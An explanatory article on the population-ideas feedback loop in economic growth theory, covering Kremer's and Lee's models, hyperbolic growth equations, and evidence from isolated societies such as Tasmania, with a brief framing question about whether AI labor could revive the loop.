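# Population, ideas and economic growth: whether AI labor could restore an old feedback loop

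## The loop between people and ideas

The population–ideas loop is a theory of long-run economic growth in which more people have more ideas, better ideas raise output, and, for most of history, higher output kept more people alive, who then had more ideas. Economists developed it to explain why the human population and economy grew very slowly for thousands of years and then quickly. It now also comes up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI), because AI labor might play the role that population growth once did.

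World population grew by an average of 0.04% a year between 10,000 BCE and 1700, according to Our World in Data's *How has world population growth changed over time?* (2023). At that rate, a population takes about 1,700 years to double. By 1962 and 1963 the rate had climbed to 2.2%, fast enough to double the population in a little over thirty years. It has since fallen to 0.9%, according to a companion page from Our World in Data.

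Income per person, by contrast, hardly moved for most of those twelve thousand years. The economist Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that it has grown by roughly 2% a year for 150 years in the United States, which has long been at or near the technological frontier (the most productive methods in use anywhere). Even the Great Depression and the Second World War look like temporary departures from a 2% line on the chart reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026).

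A theory in which growth feeds on itself can explain the long acceleration, but not the 150 years of steady growth. Assuming a constant 2% rate fits only the steady period, because 500 years of growth at that rate multiplies income about 20,000 times, and people in the 1520s would have had to live on a few dollars a year. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, finds the steady period harder to explain than the acceleration. Jones has proposed steady population growth as its source, but Roodman notes that US population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s. Jones's answer, in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth* (2021), is that more schooling, better use of talent and a rising share of effort going into research have held US growth above its long-run rate for more than fifty years, which would mean that the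 steadiness is partly luck and may not last.

In the loop, people produce ideas, ideas raise output, and higher output supports a larger population. The demographic transition, the shift from high to low death and birth rates, broke the last link because richer societies have fewer children after it. AI labor, meaning work done by AI systems in place of people, might replace that link, since a richer economy can build more computers even if its citizens do not want more children.

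### Nonrivalry and increasing returns

The loop depends on a property of ideas that economists call nonrivalry, which means that one person's use of an idea leaves no less of it for others. In a talk also titled *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones (2024) compares an idea with a computer. An employer needs 1,000 computers to make 1,000 workers more productive, but the invention of electricity can make any number of workers more productive without being repeated for each of them. Thomas Jefferson compared sharing an idea to lighting one candle from another: a man who lights his taper at mine "receives light without darkening me" (quoted in Roodman 2020, *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, which borrows the image from Jones). Ideas are nonrival even when a patent or secrecy keeps some people from using them.

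The cost of an invention does not depend on how many people will use it. Michael Kremer takes this point from the economists Kenneth Arrow and Paul Romer and builds on it in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993). Finding a better way to store grain might take ten years, whether a thousand farms adopt it or a million. A larger population has more people looking for discoveries, and each discovery is worth more in total because more people can use it.

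Nonrivalry also leads to increasing returns to scale, which means that doubling every input more than doubles output. A farmer can double his harvest by adding a second plot of equal quality, a second crew and a second set of tools, because both crews can use the same knowledge of farming. If that knowledge improves as well, output more than doubles. In *Paul Romer*, Jones (2019) reviews the work on ideas and growth for which Romer shared the 2018 economics Nobel.

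Roodman gives an example of how this speeds up growth. An economy starts with one unit each of labor, capital (buildings and machines), skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Over a generation it reinvests enough to add one unit to each. Doubling labor, capital and skills doubles output, and doubling technology doubles it again, to 4. The next generation has four times as much to reinvest, so each input rises by 4, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold, to 36. In the generation after that, each input rises by 36, to 42, and output rises 49-fold, to 1,764. Growth accelerates because the economy reinvests in technology along with everything else, not because people become thriftier or cleverer. If technology stood still, each doubling of the other inputs would only double output.

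### Malthusian economies, land and machines

The example assumed that population grows with output, an idea that comes from the English economist Thomas Malthus, who published his essay on population in 1798. In a Malthusian economy, population growth absorbs gains in output, so income per person stays near a fixed level. Suppose a village gets better seed. The harvest per person rises, more children survive, and more people work the same fields. Each extra worker adds less to the harvest than the one before, so income per person falls until births and deaths balance again. The village is then larger but about as poor as it was before. Kremer defines the level to which income returns as the income that keeps population constant. This can be above bare survival, and it can differ between countries with different incentives to have children.

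In the population series De Long (1998) uses in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, humanity grew from about 4 million in 10,000 BCE to 425 million in 1500 CE, a hundredfold increase. Over the same period, average income rose from $344 to $512 a year in 1990 dollars, and it reached $5,204 by 1990. These income figures come from the version of his estimates that makes no allowance for new kinds of goods. De Long had no direct measure of ancient incomes, so he took the relation between income and population growth observed from 1820 to the Second World War and applied it to earlier periods, explicitly assuming that the Malthusian relation had held all along. The early income figures are therefore not independent evidence for Malthus.

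Land brings income back down in this story because it is a fixed factor, an input whose quantity does not rise with output. Inputs that do grow with output are called accumulable. Machines are accumulable in any economy that reinvests part of what it makes. People are accumulable in a Malthusian economy, because more food leads to more people, but not once families respond to higher income by having fewer children.

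Whether growth speeds up depends on the balance between these inputs. Fixed land pushes toward diminishing returns as more workers and tools share the same acres, while ideas push toward increasing returns. Growth accelerates despite the fixed land if the accumulable inputs matter enough in production and ideas do not become too hard to find. If people are no longer an accumulable input, the remaining ones may be too few to sustain the acceleration. Much of the argument over AI is about whether machines could make labor accumulable again.

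Standard growth models mostly leave out this feedback. In Robert Solow's 1950s model, labor and technology grow at fixed rates regardless of output, and the economy settles into steady growth. Roodman lets output affect every input and finds that steady growth essentially disappears. The economy either shrinks toward nothing or accelerates without limit. In two of his simulations, the economy starts with plenty of people and very little of every other input. It stays in a poverty trap if those scarce inputs start at 0.03107 units, but escapes and takes off around 1800 if they start at 0.03117. He chose the second number to produce that date, so the simulation is not evidence about when or why industrialization happened. It does show how unstable the system is, and how much of the steady growth in the usual models comes from assuming it at the start.

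### Exponential, super-exponential and hyperbolic growth

"Exponential" often serves as a loose word for "fast", but it has a narrower meaning. A quantity grows exponentially when its percentage growth rate stays constant, so that every doubling takes equally long. Growth is super-exponential when the percentage rate itself rises over time. Hyperbolic growth is a special case of super-exponential growth, in which the growth rate rises as a power of the level. One equation covers both the exponential and the hyperbolic case:

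ẏ = s·y^(1+B)

Here y is the size of the thing that grows, such as population or world output, ẏ is the amount it adds per year, and s is a positive constant. Dividing both sides by y gives the percentage growth rate, s·y^B, so B measures how strongly that rate depends on size. When B = 0, the rate is s at every size, and growth is exponential. When B is above 0, the growth rate rises with size. With B = 1, doubling the population doubles its growth rate, and with B = 0.5, doubling it raises the growth rate by about 41%. When B is negative, the growth rate falls as size increases.

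The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, proposed this equation for human population in 1960. Roodman explains why they included B. If two populations each grow independently at 1% a year, their total also grows at 1%, so exponential growth fits a world in which people do not affect one another. But real people compete for land, which lowers B, and copy each other's inventions, which raises it.

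With B above 0, the solution of the equation reaches infinity at a finite date because each doubling takes less time than the one before. If B = 1 and growth starts at 2%, the first doubling takes 25 years. By then growth has reached 4%, so the second doubling takes 12.5 years, the third 6.25, and so on. The infinite series 25 + 12.5 + 6.25 + … adds up to 50 years, so the solution reaches infinity after 50 years. In general, it does so in 1/(B × the current growth rate) years. Under exponential growth at 2%, every doubling takes about 35 years, so the solution never reaches infinity at a finite date.

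Von Foerster and his colleagues fitted the equation to 2,000 years of population estimates and announced that the number of people would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. They were almost certainly joking. That date is now weeks away, and the world's population is around 8 billion and growing by less than 1% a year.

No quantity of people or goods can be infinite, so a formula that predicts infinity by a certain date must fail before then because of something it leaves out. For population, that factor was the demographic transition, which began to slow growth within a decade of the 1960 paper. Roodman's candidates for output include the time people need to adopt an innovation, which the equation treats as zero, and the depletion of natural resources as the economy grows. In one of his simulations, this depletion turns explosive growth into a collapse.

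He does not think the infinity makes the equation worthless, and this seems right. A model can describe ten thousand years well and break down in the next fifty. As far as the equation shows, the breakdown could as easily come after another large acceleration as before one. It would be a mistake to read the date as a forecast, and nearly as big a mistake to treat its absurdity as proof that growth cannot speed up again.

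### From Malthus to Kremer

Malthus explained how more output leads to more people, which is half of the loop. He had no comparable explanation of where better technology comes from, and without one his theory implies stagnation.

In 1965 the Danish economist Ester Boserup argued that need drives invention. In her account, a population that outgrows what its present methods can feed is forced to adopt more productive ones. She therefore saw population pressure, which Malthus expected to end in misery, as a cause of progress in farming. Kremer objects that if need were the main driver, people should have put less effort into invention as they became richer, but technological change sped up as incomes rose. His objection is strongest for the last two centuries, when incomes rose most, and weaker for early farmers, whose incomes changed little.

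Kuznets (1960), in *Population Change and Aggregate Output*, makes an argument that does not depend on population pressure. He supposes, for illustration, that 0.05% of people are geniuses, so a million people include 500 of them and ten million include 5,000. Because their discoveries are useful to everyone, income per person should grow faster in the larger population. Kuznets also expects each of the 5,000 to achieve more than each of the 500, for two reasons. Discoveries in one field help people in others, as chemistry helps physicists, so a larger group that covers more fields will make more of these connections. Creative people also do better work when surrounded by many others, which is why so much creative work happens in large cities.

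Kuznets called his argument "clearly venturesome". It assumes that the additional people are as well educated and equipped as those already there, which he granted might not hold in poor countries. He admitted it also implies that better training could not make up for smaller numbers. And he reported that differences in population growth did not appear to explain why some countries' incomes grew faster than others'. He thought diminishing returns to research were a remote possibility because the universe is so vast relative to what we know. That judgment looks weaker today, since later work by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, which Roodman discusses, found that the returns to research spending have fallen over the last century.

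In *The Economics of Population Growth* (1977) and *The Ultimate Resource* (1981), the American economist Julian Simon also argued that a larger population has more potential inventors. Neither he nor Kuznets had built a formal model of the whole loop.

In 1988 the demographer Ronald Lee published a model in which population grows faster when output per person is higher, as in Malthus, and technology grows faster when population is larger. Kremer attributes the second relation to Boserup, and Roodman attributes it to Kuznets. The equations are compatible with both readings, since a larger population could speed up invention by increasing the need for it or by adding potential inventors. Growth in Lee's model accelerates forever but never reaches infinity in finite time, so it is super-exponential but not hyperbolic.

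Kremer kept Lee's structure and assumed that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are, so twice as many people make twice as many inventions. Kuznets had modern, educated societies in mind, but Kremer applied his argument as far back as a million years ago. He defends this by arguing that in a Malthusian economy population rises because technology has improved, so the added people are no poorer than those before them and have no reason to be less inventive. Poor, populous countries are not an obvious counterexample, since ideas cross borders. Kremer observes that Belgium was richer than Zaire, with fewer people, because it was better able to use what the rest of the world had invented. In the simplest form of his theory, the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, which is the equation above with B = 1.

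## The model in equations

### Kremer's simple model

Kremer starts with a formula for total output, which depends on technology, people and land:

Y = A · P^α · T^(1−α)

T is the quantity of land, and α lies between 0 and 1. Doubling technology doubles output. Doubling people and land together also doubles output, because the exponents α and 1 − α add up to 1. Doubling people alone raises output by less than that. The quantity of land never changes, so Kremer measures it in units that make T equal to 1, and it drops out of the formula. He also leaves out tools and buildings, and notes that including them would not change the analysis much. In the lecture notes *Michael Kremer's population-breeds-ideas model*, Groth (2014) leaves them out because they mattered little before industrialization.

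Dividing output by population gives income per person:

Y/P = A / P^(1−α)

With land and technology fixed, a larger population therefore means lower income per person, and land's share of output, 1 − α, determines how much lower. Kremer calls one-third a generous estimate of that share. Sharecropping landlords usually take less than half the crop, and even very poor economies have work that needs little land, such as processing food, making clothes and building shelters. If land's share is one-third, α is two-thirds, and doubling the population cuts income per person by about 21%.

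Next comes the Malthusian assumption, in which m stands for the income per person that keeps population constant. In the simple version of the model, Kremer assumes that population adjusts at once, so income per person always equals m. Setting A / P^(1−α) equal to m and solving for P gives the number of people that a given technology can support:

P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α))

When α is two-thirds, the exponent 1/(1−α) is 3, so a 1% improvement in technology supports about 3% more people. In general, population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Because land's share is small, it takes many extra people to bring income back down to m after an improvement.

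That leaves invention. Besides giving everyone the same chance of inventing something, Kremer assumes that each invention raises technology by a certain percentage. Technology's growth rate is then proportional to the number of people:

Ȧ/A = gP

Here Ȧ is the amount technology rises in a year, and g is research productivity per person. Since population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology,

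Ṗ/P = gP / (1−α)

This is von Foerster's equation with B = 1. Kremer derived it from assumptions about farming, births and invention, while von Foerster and his colleagues did not base it on an economic model.

The income level m does not appear in the last equation. A society whose population stops growing at a higher income has fewer people for any given technology, so it invents more slowly, but two societies of the same size grow at the same rate whatever their living standards. Growth speeds up because larger populations invent faster. Kremer points out that if technology improved at a constant rate regardless of population, population would grow exponentially, at a rate unrelated to its size. In biologists' models of animals with a limited food supply, growth slows as numbers rise because the animals approach the limit and do nothing to raise it.

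### A worked example

Suppose population grows by 0.5% a year for every billion people alive, which is close to what Kremer estimates from the long-run record. The growth rate is then 0.25% a year with half a billion people, 0.5% with one billion and 1% with two billion.

The time each doubling takes is easiest to find by following 1/P, the reciprocal of population. When growth is proportional to population, the reciprocal falls by the same amount every year:

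1/P(t) = 1/P(0) − kt

In the example, k is 0.005, with population in billions and time in years. A population of half a billion has a reciprocal of 2. The reciprocal falls to 1 (one billion people) after 200 years, to 0.5 (two billion) after another 100, and to 0.25 (four billion) after another 50. It reaches zero 400 years after the start, when the population in the formula becomes infinite.

Each doubling of population also quadruples the number of people added per year, from 1.25 million at half a billion to 5 million at one billion and 20 million at two billion. According to *A Compact Mathematical Model of the World System Economic and Demographic Growth* (2012), yearly additions rose with the square of population for most of human history, and Kremer's model explains why.

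The actual doublings up to four billion were not far from these figures. Interpolating in Kremer's population table gives about 250 years for the rise from half a billion to one billion, about 110 for the next doubling, and a little over 40 for the doubling from two to four billion. This is only a loose check, since the 0.5% came from the same data. The doubling from four to eight billion should have taken 25 years, but it took about 50.

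### When ideas get harder to find

In the simple model, an inventor adds the same percentage to technology in the Stone Age as in the steam age. Charles Jones argued in 1992 that this was arbitrary, and proposed a more general equation, which Kremer adopts:

Ȧ = g · P^λ · A^φ

Kremer writes ψ for λ. If λ is 1, twice as many people have twice as many ideas. A λ below 1 means people partly duplicate each other's work, and a λ above 1 means they help each other enough to outweigh the duplication, as Kuznets expected. The exponent φ describes how existing technology affects how much new technology people create. With φ = 1, each person adds a constant percentage to technology, as in the simple model. With φ = 0, each person adds a constant amount, which is a shrinking percentage as technology improves. With φ below 0, even the amount shrinks, because people have already found the easy ideas.

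To see what this does to population, first divide by A to get technology's growth rate:

Ȧ/A = g · P^λ / A^(1−φ)

In a Malthusian economy technology and population move together, since A = m · P^(1−α). Putting this in place of A, and multiplying by 1/(1−α) as before, gives

Ṗ/P = constant · P^(λ − (1−φ)(1−α))

The exponent on P is the B of the hyperbolic equation. Population growth speeds up if B is positive, which requires

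λ > (1−φ)(1−α)

The left side is the gain from having more people to look for ideas. On the right, 1 − φ measures how much harder each percentage gain becomes as technology improves, and 1 − α measures how much technology must improve to support a larger population. Their product therefore measures how much harder each percentage gain becomes as the population grows.

With φ = 0, λ = 1 and a land share of one-third, technology must improve by 26% for the population to double. Each further percentage gain in technology is then 26% harder, but twice as many people are working on it. Population growth therefore rises by a factor of 2/1.26, or about 1.6, whereas it would have doubled in the simple model. Kremer uses the same case to show that his conclusion still holds after the change, since growth is then proportional to population to the power of two-thirds. If he adds capital and lowers land's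 share to 10%, the power is 0.9.

Whether growth accelerates depends heavily on land's share. With λ = 1 and a share of one-third, growth accelerates as long as φ is above −2. With a share of 10%, the threshold falls to −9. Roodman reports that the estimates of Bloom and his colleagues for the United States between 1930 and 2015 correspond to a φ of about −2.1. Research that difficult would just prevent acceleration at the higher land share and leave it nearly intact at the lower one. The modern figure means that nonrivalry alone does not guarantee acceleration, but it does not refute the theory, because nobody has comparable estimates for early farmers, for whom ideas may have been much easier to find.

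The same formula also applies when research depends on spending. Suppose a society spends a constant fraction of its output on research, and technology rises by an amount proportional to that spending. Output is A · P^α, so this is the general equation with φ = 1 and λ = α. The condition holds, and the population growth rate is again proportional to population to the power of α.

Groth sets λ to 1 and works out what happens above, on and below the dividing line. Above it, growth accelerates. On it, technology and population grow at constant rates forever. Below it, they keep growing, but more and more slowly. In the last two cases the economy never escapes the Malthusian trap, because population can always keep up with technology. Income stays near m, so living standards don't rise even though technology keeps improving.

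Groth also shows that the choice of assumptions can easily determine whether growth accelerates. Daron Acemoglu's growth textbook presents two versions of the model. Both assume that doubling technology raises output as much as doubling land would, so the population that the land can support is proportional to technology. In one version, each person adds a constant amount to technology. Technology then rises each year in proportion to population, and both grow at a constant rate. In the other version, each person adds a constant percentage, and growth accelerates. Groth calls the shared assumption about technology and land arbitrary, and finds that growth accelerates for a much wider range of values than the textbook's two cases suggest.

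### What values do λ and φ have?

If population growth has been roughly proportional to population over most of history, then λ − (1−φ)(1−α) must be about 1. Many pairs of λ and φ satisfy this condition. Kremer considers an extreme pair, λ = 0 and φ = 4 (with α = 2/3), for which the number of people has no effect on invention. Technology speeds up by itself, population follows it, and the historical record of population looks the same. The match between the simple model and the record is therefore not enough to show that people are the source of ideas.

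Kremer rejects this alternative because it conflicts with recent growth. With φ = 4, technology's growth rate rises with the cube of its level. Technology roughly doubled after the Second World War, so its growth rate should have risen eightfold, but it did not.

Kremer extends the argument to every φ above 1. The growth rate would then rise faster and faster, even with a constant population. Growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, so it should have risen by more than another 1.5 percentage points in the twentieth, passing 3.5%. It did not, and Kremer concludes that φ is at most 1. The term (1−φ)(1−α) then cannot be negative, so λ must be about 1 or more for the historical pattern to hold.

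The weak point in Kremer's argument is that he uses modern growth to infer how invention worked in the distant past. He admits that φ could have been about 4 until recently and then fallen below 1. He finds this less plausible than a theory in which research needs people, partly because it would mean that inventions now do less to prompt further inventions, even though science has become more systematic. This judgment is reasonable, but the population record does not require it. His comparison of isolated regions is better evidence on this point because it does not depend on how fast technology grew recently.

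To find exact values, Kremer needs a second equation, and he takes it from modern growth, following a suggestion by the economist Robert Lucas. Suppose population grows at a steady rate n that no longer depends on output. From the general equation, technology's growth rate stays constant only if P^λ and A^(1−φ) grow equally fast. That happens when

Ȧ/A = λn / (1−φ)

The central result of semi-endogenous growth theory is that lasting growth in technology requires a growing population. If the population stopped growing, technological growth would fade toward zero.

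Kremer assumes that technology grows at 2% a year and population at 1% in the most inventive economies, so λ/(1−φ) = 2, or λ = 2(1−φ). With land's share at one-third, the historical equation is λ − (1−φ)/3 = 1. Substituting for λ gives (5/3)(1−φ) = 1, so φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5. These values imply that percentage gains get harder as technology improves, and that each person is somewhat more inventive in a larger population.

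Two equations with two unknowns always produce an answer here, so the calculation cannot test the model. The answer is also sensitive to the inputs. If the lasting rate of technological growth were 1% a year, φ would be −1/2 and λ would be 3/2, and the amount each person adds would shrink as technology advanced. Jones's argument that growth in recent decades has run above its long-run rate supports using a lower rate like this. It seems safer to keep Kremer's inequalities, in which φ is no more than 1 and λ is about 1 or more, and to treat φ = 2/5 and λ = 6/5 as an illustration.

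### Lee's version, which never reaches infinity

Ronald Lee's 1988 model has the same parts as Kremer's. According to *The big challenges in modeling human and environmental well-being*, it was the first dynamic model to combine the Malthusian feedback with Boserup's. The important mathematical difference is that the growth rates of population and technology in Lee's model, as Roodman writes it, depend on the logarithms of population and technology, while in Kremer's they depend on powers.

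The logarithm of a quantity rises by the same amount each time the quantity doubles. So in a simplified version of Lee's model that includes only population, each doubling of population adds a fixed number of percentage points to the growth rate, while in Kremer's simple model it doubles the growth rate. Suppose both models start with one billion people and growth of 0.5% a year, and each doubling adds 0.25 percentage points in Lee's version.

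| Population | Kremer's form | Lee's form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 billion | 100 years | 112 years |
| 2 to 4 billion | 50 years | 80 years |
| 4 to 8 billion | 25 years | 62 years |
| 8 to 16 billion | 12.5 years | 51 years |
| All later doublings together | 12.5 years | no limit |

In Lee's form, each doubling of population takes less time than the last, but the times shrink so slowly that their sum is infinite, so population is finite at every date. Roodman describes the paths in the full model as double exponentials, meaning that the logarithm of population grows exponentially. After ten doublings, growth in the example would be 3% a year in Lee's form and 512% in Kremer's.

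Kremer's simplification of the Malthusian part also matters. He usually held income per person constant because he had no estimates of world output that went back as far as his population figures. That reduced a model of two quantities to a single equation for population, the one von Foerster had used. Lee and Kremer thus give much the same economic explanation, which supports acceleration, but whether the acceleration is strong enough to produce a date like 2026 depends on the choice of equation.

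### Which assumptions the result needs

Acceleration requires only that larger populations produce enough additional ideas, even if each person produces fewer. With φ = 1, any λ above 0 is enough. With φ = 0 and land's share at one-third, λ has to be above one-third, so doubling the population must raise the flow of ideas by more than about 26%. That can happen even if people duplicate a good deal of each other's work.

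Inventiveness might also depend on income, in which case a sudden rise in population, for instance because people began to want more children, could slow invention by making everyone poorer. Kremer calculates that, with land's share at one-third, total invention would fall only if each person's inventiveness rose faster than the cube of income, so a 10% rise in income would have to make people at least a third more inventive. With capital in the model and land's share at 10%, the threshold rises from the cube to the seventh power. Over the long run the problem mostly disappears, since population in a Malthusian economy grows without making people poorer. Institutions can also make one country or century far more inventive than another, and Kremer accepts that they may matter more than population over short periods. The long-run result still holds if those differences average out and do not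 depend on population.

Population takes time to adjust, and the fuller version of Kremer's model allows for this. If people need time to have children, population can grow only while income per person is above m. As technology improves faster, population has to grow faster to keep pace, which requires income further above m. Income per person therefore rises gradually, which the simple model rules out. The simple model is a good approximation while population responds quickly compared with the pace of invention, but it must eventually fail because invention keeps speeding up and the response does not.

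This is also why Groth says that the equation stops applying well before it reaches infinity. Suppose human populations can grow by at most 3% a year. In the worked example, growth would reach that limit when the population is 6 billion, 33 years before the equation reaches infinity. After that, output grows faster than population, and income per person starts to rise for good. The simple model would therefore break down even if birth rates never fell.

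The acceleration ends if population stops responding, though a delay in the response does not prevent it. With a constant population, technology grows at a constant rate if φ is 1 and at a falling rate if φ is below 1. Since Kremer rules out a φ above 1, the loop needs some input to research that grows when output grows, which for most of history was people.

Kremer's equations also have no term for forgetting. He notes that adding one could make technology stand still or decline in a small enough population, and that such a society might die out. If lost knowledge reduced the number of people the land can support by 0.001% a year in the worked example, a population below 2 million would shrink, because it would invent less than it forgot. Growth in a population above 2 million would still accelerate. Roodman's poverty trap has a similar threshold. Kremer thinks that forgetting matters little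 for the world as a whole, which seems right for the last ten thousand years. It is less obvious for the earliest part of his series. He puts the number of humans at about 1 million in 300,000 BCE, when even this rate of loss would have cancelled all progress.

The last assumption is that ideas spread across the world. In the equation for world population, everyone is a potential source of ideas for everyone else, and each idea is useful from the moment someone has it. If ideas took a fixed time to come into use, even just a year, growth would be slower but would still accelerate. The infinity would disappear, because this year's growth would depend on last year's population, which is always finite.

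A complete lack of contact has a larger effect. Suppose the one billion people in the worked example live in ten isolated regions of equal size. Each region can draw only on its own 100 million people, so it grows at 0.05% a year instead of the 0.5% of a connected world, and the infinite date moves from 200 years away to 2,000. Growth still accelerates in every region, but it depends on the number of people who can learn from one another, which may be far smaller than the world's population. If the isolated regions differ in size, the larger ones should develop more advanced technology. Kremer tests this prediction on lands that rising seas separated at the end of the last ice age.

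## Did larger isolated societies invent more?

Isolated societies allow a cleaner test of whether people are the source of ideas than modern countries do, because each has only its own inventors. Comparing modern countries reveals little because ideas cross their borders.

### Five regions after the ice age

Around 10,000 BCE, melting ice raised the seas and flooded the land bridges between several inhabited regions. For most of the time from then until 1500, the Old World (Africa, Asia and Europe), the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island had almost no contact with one another. Kremer treats this as a natural experiment. He assumes that all five regions began with the same technology and population density, so those with more land had more people and therefore more inventors. By 1500, the larger regions should have had better technology and therefore denser populations.

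The technological ranking in 1500 matches the theory. The Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had farming, cities and elaborate calendars. Mainland Australians were hunter-gatherers, as were Tasmanians, who lacked the mainland's boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. On Flinders Island, which Kremer gives as about 680 square kilometers, the population died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

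| Region | Land (million km²) | People per km², about 1500 | Kremer's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 83.98 | 4.85 | 4.85 (set to match) |
| Americas | 38.43 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.69 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

If technology were unrelated to population and every ranking were equally likely, the four regions in the table would have a 1 in 24 chance of ranking in the same order by technology as by land area. That is the strongest evidence a ranking of four regions can provide. Adding Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120. Historians also knew the ranking long before Kremer built his model, so he did not predict it.

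The population densities are a harder test. Kremer starts every region at 0.031 people per square kilometer and chooses the research productivity that brings the Old World to 4.85 by 1500. His equation then gives roughly the right densities for Australia and Tasmania. Australia has more than 100 times as much land as Tasmania, but both populations were so small that 11,500 years of invention should hardly have changed either density. For the Americas, the actual density was more than six times the prediction. Kremer's population figure there is at the low end of the estimates, and a higher one would make the error larger.

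To match the Old World, Kremer also needs population to grow by 3.35% a year for every billion people, nearly seven times the 0.5% in the earlier worked example. At that rate, the Old World's population in the formula becomes infinite around 1573. Because 1500 is so close to that date, small changes in the starting figures have enormous effects on that year's result. If Kremer assumes 10 million people in 10,000 BCE instead of 4 million, and treats sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region, his prediction for the Americas rises to about 0.2. These changes are reasonable, but he made them after seeing the error, so the ranking is better evidence than the calibration.

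Larger regions also tended to have other advantages. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), Jared Diamond argues that Eurasia got ahead partly because farming began early in the Fertile Crescent, while Australia had no major crops or animals to domesticate. He adds that crops spread more easily across Eurasia, along similar latitudes, than from north to south through the Americas. If he is right, Australia might have had no farming even with a larger population. Kremer's five regions are too few to separate the effect of the number of inventors from that of the plants and animals available to them.

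Population density is a doubtful measure of technology among hunter-gatherers. Dow and Reed (2008), in *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture*, argue that climate drove population before farming and that technology had at most a faint effect. They cite a study of 167 societies in which rainfall, frost, slope and habitat diversity predicted hunter-gatherer density. Much of Australia is desert, so its low density may have little to do with how much its people invented. Tools are better evidence for comparing Australia and Tasmania. Both populations were hunter-gatherers, so a lack of crops cannot explain why their tools differed so much. Diamond himself attributed Tasmania's simpler technology to its small population.

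### The dispute over Tasmania

When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used only about 24 kinds of tools, according to Henrich's *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, sewn bark canoes and fishing spears with several prongs. Tasmanians had once made bone tools as well. At the Rocky Cape site, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. Bone tools disappear from the archaeological record about 3,500 years ago.

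Henrich's model explains how a society could lose useful skills. Each of N learners tries to copy the most skilled person. Most copies are worse than the original, but occasionally a lucky error or an experiment produces a better one, and the next generation copies that. The more learners there are, the more likely it is that at least one of them improves on the original. In each generation, average skill changes by

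−a + b(0.577 + ln N)

Here a measures how much a typical copy falls short, b measures how widely copies vary, and ln N is the natural logarithm of the number of learners. If a is eight times b, the skill needs about 1,670 learners to survive, so it improves with 4,000 learners and decays with 1,000. An easier skill, for which a is only six times b, needs about 230 learners and improves with either number. This would explain how Tasmanians could lose bone tools while their stone tools became finer. Henrich estimates that about 800 to 1,000 people in a population of 4,000 could have learned a given skill.

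Extra people matter less in Henrich's model than in Kremer's. Each doubling of N adds a fixed amount to the change in skill, whereas in Kremer's model doubling the population doubles technology's growth rate. Henrich's model therefore gives a reason to expect very small societies to fall behind, but much less reason to expect large ones to keep accelerating.

Some archaeologists think Tasmanians gave up tools they did not need in a cold maritime climate. Henrich disputes this by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, at the southern tip of South America, which is farther south and has similar winds and vegetation. Its people also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, but they had bows, fishing nets and sewn canoes, and they used seven different tools to make a bone-tipped arrow in fourteen steps. They were at least twice as numerous as the Tasmanians and had kept in contact with larger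 groups to the north. The comparison makes cold an unlikely explanation, but it cannot separate the effects of population size and contact.

Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, question whether there was a general decline. They argue that bone points are the only kind of artifact Tasmanians are known to have stopped making. Making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough surface. Tasmanians went on making woven baskets, bark canoes and waterproof shelters, which were harder to make. If the population had become too small to preserve difficult skills, those harder items should have disappeared before bone points.

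They also object that Henrich's result depends on everyone copying the best person. In their simulations, population size makes no difference if children learn only from a parent or copy whatever is most common. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues reply in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that people usually learn from their parents first and later from experts. Among the Aka, who are foragers in Central Africa, for example, boys learn to hunt from great elephant hunters. Henrich's original paper already included a version in which people copy the best person only part of the time, and it needed the same number of learners.

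That version assumes that children copy their parents with no loss of skill on average. If copying a parent were as error-prone as copying an expert, and people learned from each half the time, the skill that needed 1,670 learners would need about 2.8 million. Whether the model holds up therefore depends on how much people learn from experts and how accurately they learn from their parents, not just on whether they learn from experts at all.

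The theory's defenders deferred discussion of Tasmania to a separate paper and wrote that little in their theory depends on it. Kremer's model depends less on Tasmania than Henrich's does. It requires only that a small population invents more slowly, so it would fit the evidence even if Tasmanians never had most of the missing tools. The evidence that Tasmanians lacked many mainland tools is much stronger than the evidence that they once had those tools and lost them.

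### Toolkits and population elsewhere

*Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (Kline and Boyd, 2010) compared the fishing and shellfish-gathering tools of ten Pacific island societies around the time of early European contact. The largest, Hawaii, had 275,000 people. The paper counted each society's tools and the working parts in each tool. The science writer Matt Ridley gives the examples of a stick for prying clams off a reef, which counted as one part, and a baited bamboo crab trap, which counted as sixteen. Societies with more people had more kinds of tools and more complicated ones.

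*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports a similar result for a larger sample of 40 small groups that farmed or herded. With all quantities in logarithms, population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tool types and 39% of the variation in the total number of tool parts. Population was still the only significant variable when the analysis also allowed for the risk of food shortages.

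Both toolkit studies fit the idea that people produce technology, but they do not show whether population drove technology or the reverse. Better fishing or farming tools can feed more people, so a correlation between tools and population could come from the Malthusian half of the loop. Kremer's comparison largely avoids this problem because it uses land area, which inventions did not change, instead of population.

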